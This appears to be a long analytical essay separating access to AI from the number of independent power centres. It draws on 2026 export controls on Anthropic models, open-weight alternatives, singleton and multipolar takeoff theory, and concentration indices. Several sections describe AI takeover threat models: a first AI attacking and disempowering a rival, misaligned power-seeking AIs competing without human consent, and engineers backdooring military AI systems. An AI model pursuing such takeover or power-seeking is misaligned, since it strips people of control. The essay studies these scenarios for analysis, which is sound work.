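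The order also raised the question of whether users of a hosted model receive anything a government could call an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on two powers, one to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and one to inform a company that specific exports require a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people who send prompts and get answers have probably not received the technology, since they never see the weights.

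The department could answer that users might extract the model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this with the treatment of ordinary software. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the source code that programmers write counts as an export, but giving them the compiled program that a computer runs doesn't, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the comparison holds, the government had strong practical control over hosted access but weak legal authority over it, in both cases because the weights had never left the supplier's control.

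### Tiered access in 2026

Access to the two models returned in steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of organisations at over 100, all American companies or federal agencies. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in June, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

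Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June because, he said, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to assign staff to help test them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its partners at home and abroad.

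Fable 5 came back slightly changed, with a new Anthropic classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Customers who had built their work around the original version could not keep it.

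In the same month, OpenAI restricted a model at the government's request. Wingrove and Metz report that it previewed GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners and planned to release it more widely in the following weeks. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, which wanted to make sure its own defences were strong enough. Another person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime".

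Shevlane discussed tiered access in 2022, and Anthropic had practised it since April 2026, when it first gave Mythos to a limited group. Until June, a company needed only an invitation from Anthropic to get Mythos. Under Lutnick's letter, it also needed a place on a government list. A bank on that list would have had one of the most powerful cybersecurity tools, far beyond what Fable 5 offered the public, but no more independent control than a member of the public, because either Anthropic or the government could take the tool away.

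### The turn to open-weight models

The suspension made open-weight models more attractive to people who relied on Fable 5. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that it was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Around the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks.

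The evidence that customers switched because of the suspension is weaker. Dawn cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many models. Between January and June, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33%, and DeepSeek took a clear lead. But most of that period came before 12 June, and the rising cost of closed models was already driving people to open ones. OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to move between models, so its figures may not reflect what other customers do.

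The six questions show what a customer would have gained and lost by switching from one of Anthropic's models to GLM-5.2 at the start of July.

| Question | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Selected organisations | Anthropic's customers worldwide | Anyone |
| Which capabilities? | Cyber abilities with fewer safeguards | A weaker model answers requests that look dangerous | All of them, since users can remove safeguards |
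| What terms and price? | By invitation, for defensive security work | Subscription or usage credits; Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days | Free to download; users pay for chips or hosting |
| Can users modify it? | They don't receive the weights | They don't receive the weights | Yes |
| Can anyone withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | Not from those who have a copy |
| How far does it trail the best? | At the frontier, especially in cybersecurity | Same underlying model, with restrictions | Close behind on several benchmarks |

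Neither Anthropic nor the American government could have deleted a copy of GLM-5.2 that a customer had already downloaded. The customer would still have needed chips to run it, and a company that rents chips from a cloud provider can lose access to them. It would be better off than a Fable 5 user, because it could move the same file to another provider if it could find one. Only a customer with enough chips of its own could have kept running the model without anyone's permission.

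Having a copy of one model also gives no right to the next. The developer decides each time whether to publish, and people who built on the previous version have no say. Dawn describes Meta, once a vocal advocate of open models, as having stepped back from them, but Zuckerberg announced several new ones two months after the suspension. The old copy still works, but it falls further behind the frontier, which matters most to those who want to hold power of their own.

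Governments may also restrict open models as they become more capable. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if Mythos-level models count as risky, China won't want them to be open either. A European company that had moved to Chinese models to escape US government decisions would then keep the models it had downloaded, but it would need the Chinese government's consent to get anything better.

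## Multipolar scenarios and multipolar takeoff

Scholars of international relations use "polarity" to mean the number of centres of power in the world. For example, a European company that has to choose between American and Chinese AI depends on two governments, neither of which can simply overrule the other. Writers on AI have borrowed the term, but they also apply it to firms and AI systems, and they often have in mind a much more powerful single pole than diplomats do.

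### Polarity among states

In international relations, a system is unipolar if it has one centre of power, bipolar if it has two and multipolar if it has three or more. The standard examples are the Cold War for bipolarity and the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower, for unipolarity. Writers on AI usually call any world with more than one pole multipolar, so they would apply the term to a race between only the United States and China, which would be bipolar in the international relations sense.

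Poles are hard to count even when they are all states. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* reports that scholars still disagree about whether today's international system is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Some reject the concept because they think it is too narrow to capture what shapes international politics.

A sole superpower also has less power than the word "unipolar" suggests. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that the world will stay multipolar in the coming decades, meaning that no actor will be able to do as it likes if everyone else unites against it. He says human civilisation has always been multipolar in this sense, even just after the Cold War, because other nations and corporations could still check the American government.

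AI might change that. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage in AI could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Anarchy here means that no authority stands above the states, as was the case both during the Cold War and in the 1990s. In a hierarchy, one actor would stand above all the others.

### Bostrom's singleton

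In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called this extreme form of unipolarity a "singleton". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom leaves almost everything else about a singleton open. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It might not even have a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as a single agency. He would also count a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, if it spread to everyone and coordinated their behaviour closely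 enough. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton can contain many different people and organisations with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving people to run everything else. So a world with many firms, parties and AI systems isn't multipolar if one agency can overrule them all. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

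Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend towards larger social units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. This is fairly weak evidence, since the trend could stop at a handful of large blocs, and the number of independent states has risen greatly since 1945. Bostrom called the question open and noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make certain kinds of singleton harder to form.

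Chapter 11 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses multipolar scenarios, in which society has to deal with several competing superintelligent systems. Much of the chapter is about economics. In the section "Of horses and men", Bostrom imagines machines that are cheaper and more skilful than human workers in almost every job. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry that mentions the book, defines a multipolar scenario more simply as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

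### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Whether one agent takes over may depend on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a slow takeoff as continuous progress that outsiders can observe, and a fast takeoff as a sudden jump in capability, too fast for outsiders to follow. A slow takeoff could still be quick by everyday standards, since the review allows for faster-than-exponential growth.

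A takeoff leads to a singleton if one project gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to take control. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter of his book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain its position indefinitely. A state that could conquer the world this week but not next week would meet Bostrom's definition, but it would meet the newer one only if it could use the week to make its position permanent.

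How much technology a decisive strategic advantage requires depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

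The United States didn't try, so this example can't settle the question, but it shows that an actor can have a large military advantage without using it to take over the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to form a singleton if it could. An AI might take a gamble that people may avoid because it could destroy them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how an actor that wanted to make its position permanent could use threats or force to stop every other AI programme.

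### How a lead becomes decisive

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap produced by a given lead in time. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2³ = 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, the leader is 2¹³, or more than 8,000, times as capable. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. With a lead like that, a takeoff lasting decades would probably leave several projects close together, but one lasting weeks could be over before the second project began its own.

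Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a guest section of Grace's post that a small group that invents a new technology doesn't normally come to dominate. The group usually sells or leases its invention, the rest of the world does more research than the group can, and larger groups overtake it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

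Budgets have grown a great deal since 2014. A 10,000-fold increase on a billion dollars is $10 trillion, and OpenAI, with about $50 billion committed to compute in 2026, would need only a 200-fold increase to reach the same figure. If productivity rises in step with capability, a developer with that budget and a three-month lead would need capability to double about every 12 days, which is still extraordinarily fast, compared with about once a week for Christiano's team.

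A reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what it needs. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave his imaginary team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with theft.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, set economics aside in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. In their basic model, the first advanced AI attacks the second as soon as it can, while the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack permanently disempowers the second AI if the defence isn't ready, and fails if it is. The model has four quantities:

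- TT, the time an AI needs for takeoff
- LT, the lag between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second
- AT, the time it takes to plan and carry out the attack
- DT, the time it takes to prepare the defence

Measured from the start of the first takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. TT cancels out, so only one AI survives if AT < LT + DT. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. With a lag of 60 days, the leader wins because 30 is less than 70. With a lag of 15 days, LT + DT is only 25 days, so the defence is ready five days before the attack and two AIs remain.

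Forecasters can use the model even though nobody knows these times in advance. The leader always wins if either LT or DT is longer than AT, so a forecaster should think a unipolar outcome is at least as likely as that condition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take only days. With the probabilities they assign in that example, the minimum is 92%.

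In this model, the length of the takeoff does not affect how many AIs survive, which seems to contradict the doublings example. The result assumes that takeoff takes both AIs the same time and that an attack defeats any AI without a finished defence, even one almost as capable as the attacker. If such an AI could improvise a defence, the length of the takeoff would matter, because a slow takeoff leaves rivals nearly equal in capability.

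A small lead in AI may give little advantage over a close rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the idea that, at some level of capability, an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those just one level below. A very advanced AI might easily defeat today's systems and still fail against one only slightly behind it. Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives a mathematical reason. An agent that wants to dominate others has to predict what they will do, and the computation needed often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If looking one move further ahead doubles the computation, a thousand times more computing power adds only about ten moves.

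Secrecy can protect a lead, since rivals can't copy or prepare for something they don't know about. According to Grace's summary, governments could easily monitor a very large project but might never find a small one kept secret from the outset. Keeping the secret would be difficult, though. *Against racing to AGI* argues that, with the cybersecurity of 2025, developers couldn't prevent states from stealing their models, so a skilled enough competitor might always catch up by theft. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps out possible takeoffs, adds that once rivals know a method works, they may reproduce it faster than the leader can find the next one. The leader may also give up its secrets by choice. If it earns the most by selling its advances, they will spread, but if it gains more by using them to improve its own AI, it will hoard them and may pull further ahead.

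A visible lead is also dangerous because foreign governments might fear that the leader would use it to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". They might risk nuclear escalation to prevent this. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states would consider sabotage and military strikes for the same reason. If such an attack succeeded, several poles would remain even though no rival had caught up.

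### During takeoff, afterwards and in the long run

In a multipolar takeoff, several projects go through takeoff at about the same time. Suppose three companies reach human-level AI within six months of one another, and then one company's AI breaks into the others' data centres and disables their models. That takeoff would be multipolar but end in a singleton. Grace's summary describes a less violent version, in which the second project begins its takeoff before the first has finished. If progress is accelerating, the second could still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence.

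The reverse could also happen. One project might take off alone and then hand copies of its AI to several governments under a treaty, which would create a multipolar scenario.

Several poles may emerge from takeoff without a lasting balance between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model covers only one round of attack and defence, so it can't show whether two survivors would both still exist ten years later. *Paths to singleton* uses "stable multipolar outcome" only for a balance that lasts. Other multipolar scenarios may eventually produce a singleton, and the essay describes humanity's current situation as multipolar and potentially unstable.

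A balance of power might last because weaker powers can unite against the strongest. A leader that could defeat any one of four rivals might lose to all four together. But the rivals would have to recognise the danger, trust one another and act before the leader became stronger than all of them combined. Takahashi points out that an agent might also gain a temporary lead by chance and turn it into a decisive advantage before the others catch up. He calls this a "frozen accident", since a random event would have fixed the course of history.

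*Paths to singleton* argues that a singleton, once it exists, would be permanent because it would have the motive and the means to suppress rivals. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be permanently stable, if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He also doesn't say when a singleton will arise, so someone who shares his view can consistently expect a multipolar takeoff followed by centuries with several poles.

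### Who or what the poles are

States are the most obvious candidates for poles. They have territory, taxes and armies, and they can overrule companies, as the American government did with Anthropic in June 2026. Governments may also take over a company's lead. Bostrom expected large powers to monitor or seize AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. If the poles are states, most people have only as much influence over a pole as their country's constitution gives them, and people in weaker countries may have none.

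A firm is a pole only if no government can simply impose its will on it. Anthropic did not meet this standard in June, although it had a frontier model. Several leading developers can therefore count as a single pole if they all have to obey the same state. A firm with superintelligent AI might be different, because any group controlling such a system would be too powerful for political checks and balances to restrain, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

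If AI systems do what people tell them, the poles are the people or institutions giving the orders, however capable the systems are. Grace notes that all the copies of one AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different parties control them. The number of AI systems is therefore a poor guide to the number of poles. For example, a dictator with a thousand systems is one pole, but there may be ten poles if ten governments each direct a few copies of the same model.

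*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also counts the people in charge separately from the AI systems. It starts with one person or group delegating to one powerful AI system, and expects both numbers to grow because others will want a share of the control and will try to build similar systems. Counting official owners can give the wrong number of poles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the risk that a hacker or an engineer might insert a backdoor into an AI system. If one engineer had a backdoor into the systems running ten countries' armies, there could be only one pole even though each country officially owned its own system.

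Autonomous AIs, which pursue goals of their own, could be poles themselves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a world where many misaligned systems, whose aims are not the ones people intended, have comparable capabilities and compete and coordinate in complex ways. The paper calls this a multipolar scenario and an example of how an existential catastrophe could come about, because what matters is whether humans have been left out of power. The AIs would limit one another's power, but none of them would need humans' consent.

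Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could keep some influence by joining a coalition of AIs, much as small states do in alliances. But they define a multipolar outcome by the number of superintelligences, so an outcome can be multipolar even if humans have no influence. Bales avoids this ambiguity by assuming a "multipolar, human-driven world", in which a variety of people and human institutions hold the power. He needs "human-driven" because "multipolar" alone wouldn't rule out a world run by machines.

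### Competing definitions

Two cases show how much definitions of "multipolar" differ. In one, a hundred AIs with different owners and designs run the world, cooperating so closely that they always act as one. In the other, a single state leads an alliance that has all the most advanced AI and that no outside country could resist.

Under LessWrong's definition, a world is multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over. Whether the world with the hundred AIs is multipolar therefore depends on what counts as one agent. *Paths to singleton* treats agents with the same goals as one because they would coordinate so well. The hundred AIs would then be a singleton, as they would under Bostrom's broad idea of an agency. The leader of the alliance has taken over only if it can overrule its allies. If they can refuse its orders and have AI of their own to back up their refusal, the world is still multipolar.

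Under another definition, a world is multipolar if conflict between its agents is a real possibility. This is useful to people who study how bargaining between AIs could break down. It also means nobody has to decide whether the hundred AIs are one agent or many, since they never fight. But the risk of conflict may not match the distribution of power. A world would count as multipolar if rebels kept rising up even though the alliance's leader could crush any rebellion, but not if it had two equally strong powers with no prospect of ever fighting.

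A third definition, close to the scenario in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires several AIs of roughly equal power. The hundred AIs meet this definition if they are about equally strong, even though nobody could play one off against another. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) avoids this problem by also requiring that the AIs have different goals and that none can destroy or control the others. Neither version covers the alliance, whose members are states. Applying the equal-power requirement to states would be too strict, because much weaker allies might still be able to stop their leader by acting together.

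| A world is multipolar if... | A hundred AIs that always act as one | An alliance led by one state |
|---|---|---|
| No single agent takes over | No, if they count as one agent | Yes, if the allies can refuse the leader's orders |
| Conflict is a real possibility | No | Depends on the risk of rebellion or war |
| Several AIs have roughly equal power | Yes, if they are about equally strong | Doesn't apply to states |

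The LessWrong definition gives the most sensible answers, provided that agents count as separate only if they could act separately when they disagreed. By this test, AIs that cooperate under a treaty any of them could leave are several agents, while AIs that have permanently merged their goals are one. Likewise, the members of the alliance are separate poles only if they could hold out against the leader in a serious dispute.

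Some writers use "multipolar" more loosely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, for instance, uses it to mean "decentralized". But decentralized AI isn't always multipolar, since a company could spread its data centres over fifty countries and control them all from one office.

### Multipolar scenarios and ecosystems

A world can contain many AIs, none of them dominant, for two reasons. Either something prevents an agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage that it could otherwise gain, or no agent could gain one at all. Takahashi distinguishes these cases in a classification of four scenarios, in a paper that first appeared in Japanese in 2018.

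In his singleton scenario, an AI improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar scenario, gaining such an advantage is technically possible, but politics or interactions between the agents prevent it. Governments might, for example, agree on a treaty because they recognise the danger of self-improving AI. In the ecosystem scenario, AI reaches a limit before any agent can gain a decisive advantage, and many agents come to depend on one another. In the upper-bound scenario, AI never becomes able to act without human instructions.

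Takahashi says that one could even regard the multipolar scenario as a kind of ecosystem made up of superintelligences, differing only in that an agent might still gain a decisive advantage. Breaking the treaty could produce a singleton in the multipolar scenario but not in the ecosystem, even if both had the same number of AIs with the same strength.

People might have little control over an ecosystem even though nobody could dominate it. Takahashi compares it to the internet and the power grid, which nobody can shut down because so much human activity depends on them. If the agents or the links between them were complex enough, people also couldn't predict how the whole ecosystem would behave.

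## Access and polarity as two separate questions

Access refers to how many people or organisations can use a capability, while polarity refers to how many actors can act independently and resist the others. Either can change without the other.

Access can be checked one user at a time, but polarity depends on how strong actors are relative to each other. A teacher in Lima can use a model if she has an internet connection, can afford it and the supplier's terms allow it, whether or not anyone in Oslo can use it. A state can keep the same army, data centres and models and still stop being a pole because a rival has become strong enough to impose its will on it. A new tool that helped every actor equally could gain billions of users without changing which actors could resist which others.

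| | One pole | More than one pole |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad access** | One supplier serves billions of people and nobody else has a comparable model | Anyone can download the best weights, and many states and firms own enough compute to run and improve them |
| **Narrow access** | One secret project has the only advanced system, and only its staff use it | Rival states each have an advanced model and keep it closed |

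The single supplier's users may get excellent medical and legal advice, and even direct AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for them. But *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) points out that users can guide an agent provided by a platform company while the company keeps ultimate control. This world has one pole only if no government can overrule the company, or if one government can overrule it and no other government can resist that government.

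When a model's weights are open, who owns the compute matters as much as who can download the weights. Suppose forty states, companies and universities each own enough chips to run the best model and keep improving it. If one stops, the others can carry on, and the public can use the model through any of them. If a single company owned nearly all the chips, people could download the same file but would have to ask that company to run it. Even with widely held compute, not all forty would be poles, because a university that runs its own model can still have to obey the police.

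A government project can fall into any of three cells in the table. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. If only the project's staff could use the system and no other country could resist its owner, this would be the secret project. If China had an equally strong project, also closed to outsiders, the two would be rival states with closed models. If the US government had no equal but sold access to the whole world, it would be the single supplier.

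The number of people with access to AI and the number of poles can change independently. Suppose only the 2,000 staff of a dominant project can use its system. The project could open the system to two billion people, which would increase access a millionfold and still leave one pole. If it instead gave one rival government a copy of the weights and enough chips, it might add only 2,000 users, but there could then be two poles.

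### The effective number of controllers

The effective number of controllers is a rough measure of how evenly different actors share control of AI. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of frontier compute, meaning the computing capacity that can train and run frontier models:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one controller's share, as a fraction. A controller with half the compute adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum, while one with a tenth adds only 0.01, so large controllers count for much more than small ones. The formula gives the same result as dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Laakso and Taagepera proposed it in 1979 for counting the parties in a parliament, and political scientists have used it since.

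Suppose four controllers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of frontier compute. The squares of these shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of controllers is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. If the shares were instead 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the sum would be 0.42 and the effective number about 2.4. With a single controller, the effective number is 1 whether it has a thousand users or four billion, because the formula doesn't include the number of users.

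The effective number measures concentration and doesn't by itself identify poles, partly because very different worlds can have the same effective number. If one controller has 50% of compute and five others have 10% each, the sum of the squares is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the effective number is 3.3, the same as in the world with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. In that world, the second and third controllers together have more compute than the first, but here all five smaller controllers would have to unite just to equal the largest. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, divides concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality between them, which the effective number combines in a single figure.

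The formula also gives odd results when one controller has more than half of the total. Dumont and Caulier (2005), in *The Effective Number of Relevant Parties*, object that a party with a majority of seats can govern alone, yet the formula still gives a number above 1. *The Effective Number of Parties* (2009) likewise calls the scores unrealistically high in such cases. Dumont and Caulier's solution is to replace each party's share of seats with its share of voting power. For this they use the Banzhaf index, which can be worked out in three steps:

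1. List every coalition that has more than half of the total.
2. For each member, count the coalitions that would lose their majority if that member left.
3. Divide each member's count by the sum of all the counts.

With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the counts are 5, 3, 3 and 1, so the largest controller has 5/12 of the voting power. The table compares the formula's results using compute with its results using voting power.

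| Invented shares of frontier compute | Effective number by compute | Effective number by voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 60, 20, 10, 10 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Voting power distinguishes the two worlds that both scored 3.3, but it isn't a count of poles either. A majority wins in a parliament because everyone has agreed to that rule, but states have no such agreement, so an actor with 60% of the compute can't simply outvote the rest. It might dominate them if AI decided wars, or it might fail to dominate a rival with 10% of the compute and a nuclear arsenal.

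The result also depends on what counts as a controller. Five companies with equal shares give an effective number of 5, but if all five have to obey one government, counting by country gives 1. Akimitsu points out that the index depends on which total the shares are measured against and on how the calculation treats small participants that a source doesn't list separately. He counts by country for the metal gallium. Almost all gallium comes from one country, so it scores close to the maximum, however many companies there produce it.

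Alliances can reduce the number of independent sides even when the shares stay the same. Four equal states give an effective number of 4, but if they form two close alliances, there may be only two sides in a serious dispute. The political scientist Wayman therefore divides bipolarity into two components, the distribution of power and the clustering of alliances. In twentieth-century data, he found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when alliances formed two camps.

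Mansfield (1993) argues in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* that scholars should use both measures. A count of poles doesn't distinguish two equal poles from two where one is twice as strong as the other, and it leaves out major powers that aren't poles. For AI, a falling effective number would be a good reason to ask whether some actors were losing the ability to resist others. Answering would take facts about weapons, laws, alliances and supplies that shares of compute don't include.

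### Two practical questions

Two questions help to classify a real case. Could the user carry on if the supplier stopped? And could the actor refuse another's terms?

The answer to the first question is often "yes, for a while". Fable 5's users had to stop at once in June 2026, but a ministry with its own copy of a model and its own data centre might continue for years, until its chips wore out. So it helps to ask how long the user could continue, and how much worse the result would be.

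Cen and colleagues write that "dependencies create power." If many organisations rely on a few suppliers for compute, data or models, those suppliers can set the terms of access and limit who enters the market. Their map can help find such suppliers, but it records relationships mentioned in public documents, not how much compute anyone owns or how easily a customer could replace a supplier. It could show a company's dozens of minor partners and miss a private contract the company couldn't survive without.

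Anyone can refuse a demand, so the second question has to be whether the refusal can last. Suppose a powerful state demands that every other country stop training large models. One country refuses and loses its supply of chips. Within a year its hospitals and banks are in trouble, and it gives in. Another refuses, uses its own chips and has enough military strength to deter an attack, so the powerful state has to bargain. Only the second country is a pole, because only it could sustain its refusal.

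An actor can pass either test and fail the other. A hobbyist running a small model on a laptop can keep using it without any supplier but can't refuse a tax demand. A nuclear-armed state whose civil servants all use a foreign chatbot would lose the chatbot if the supplier withdrew it. The loss would be inconvenient, but the state could still refuse almost any demand from the supplier's government, because its independence comes from its army and economy. If AI became central to both, the state would no longer be a pole if it lost the chatbot.

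### A singleton that answers to voters

Governance, meaning who decides what a pole does, is a third question, separate from who can use AI and how many poles there are. A single pole could hold all the power and still be directed by the public. Bostrom says that a democratic world republic could be a kind of singleton, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals and actions.

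A world republic could be both a democracy and a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including internal ones, but that supremacy belongs to the world order, not to whoever holds office. Voters could therefore remove a president, and the republic would be as supreme as before. Its laws would have to stop the president from using the republic's preventive powers against the opposition. If they failed, the republic would still be a singleton but might no longer be a democracy.

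Voters in such a republic would also have no other country to move to. Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one of many states is badly run. Its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, new technology can reach it from abroad, and better-run countries can inspire reform. None of these would help against a bad singleton. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger, but that would be its own choice. Citizens of a world republic would therefore have to rely more on courts, elections and a free press than citizens of an ordinary democracy do.

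Democratic control of AI doesn't determine who has access either, because the public may prefer to restrict access, as Seger and colleagues note. A multipolar world may also have no democracy. Ten dictators with equally strong AI would be ten poles, even though none of them would need to consult the public.

### What users can do together

A billion users have some power even if each of them depends on a supplier. They can change supplier, organise or vote, and a company or government that ignores them may regret it. These three sources of power work under different conditions.

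Customers can put pressure on a supplier if they can switch to another one. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for hosted language models, switching has become much easier. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about 2.2 equal-sized suppliers to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

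The four largest suppliers still had 81% of the market. The study calls the market "moderately concentrated", but it would count as highly concentrated under the current American threshold of 1,800. Akimitsu's figure for the use of frontier models is equivalent to nearly nine equal suppliers, almost twice as many. The amount of choice therefore depends a lot on what counts as the market.

Even when customers have many suppliers to choose from, switching only helps with problems specific to one supplier. A customer who dislikes one company's prices can move to a cheaper competitor. If she dislikes a rule that the US government applies to every American developer, she would need a foreign supplier or her own copy of a model. Switching also requires moving her work, which is hard for a company that has spent a year building its software around one model.

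Organised users have more leverage over a supplier than individuals who leave one by one, if they would really cancel together and their payments are a significant part of the supplier's income. Users who pay nothing have less leverage, although the supplier may want their data or hope to charge them later. If the supplier could earn most of its money by using its AI for its own research or trading, even paying users would lose most of their influence.

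A government can compel a supplier to act, which gives voters a power that customers lack. This works if elections are fair, the government carries out what voters want, and the supplier or something it needs is within the government's reach. A French user of an American model can vote for a French law on how the company operates in France, but she has no vote on whether the US government lets the company serve France.

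Imagining the access taken away helps show where this power comes from. A citizen who has never opened a chatbot has the same vote as one who uses it every day, because the vote comes from citizenship. The vote therefore isn't evidence that access has given anyone power. The power to cancel a subscription does depend on access, since only a customer can do it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a similar view of delegation. Handing work to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But they may also lose these gradually, without any single disaster, as they delegate more and come to depend on the systems. For example, a city council that uses AI to allocate housing might keep the legal right to overrule the system, but that right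 would be worth very little once the council had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the job.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat the people as a separate actor, alongside the state, businesses and certain advanced AI systems, and want the four to check and balance one another. They admit that their proposals rely on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies. In other countries, people may use AI just as much but have no independent courts, unions or elections through which to act together.

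Users could become a pole if they formed an organisation with its own copy of a leading model, its own data centres and enough political strength to defy governments, because they could then refuse anyone's terms. This could add a pole without changing the number of users.

### Scenarios that sort futures by centralisation

Published scenarios often place futures on a scale from centralised to decentralised, which can hide the difference between access and polarity. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes eight futures based on existing studies and 26 interviews. In four of them, several actors race closely to develop AGI, which the report calls decentralised development. In the other four, one actor leads. The futures also differ in who gains: the United States,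 its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops.

The table shows the six futures in which development continues and asks separately about use and power.

| Scenario | Development | Who uses advanced AI | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | Decentralised | Widespread use in the United States and allied countries, with limits on rivals | The United States and its allies lead, but rivals have AGI too |
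| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | Both rivals' armies, economies and societies, and countries they try to tie to their systems | The United States and China, roughly equal |
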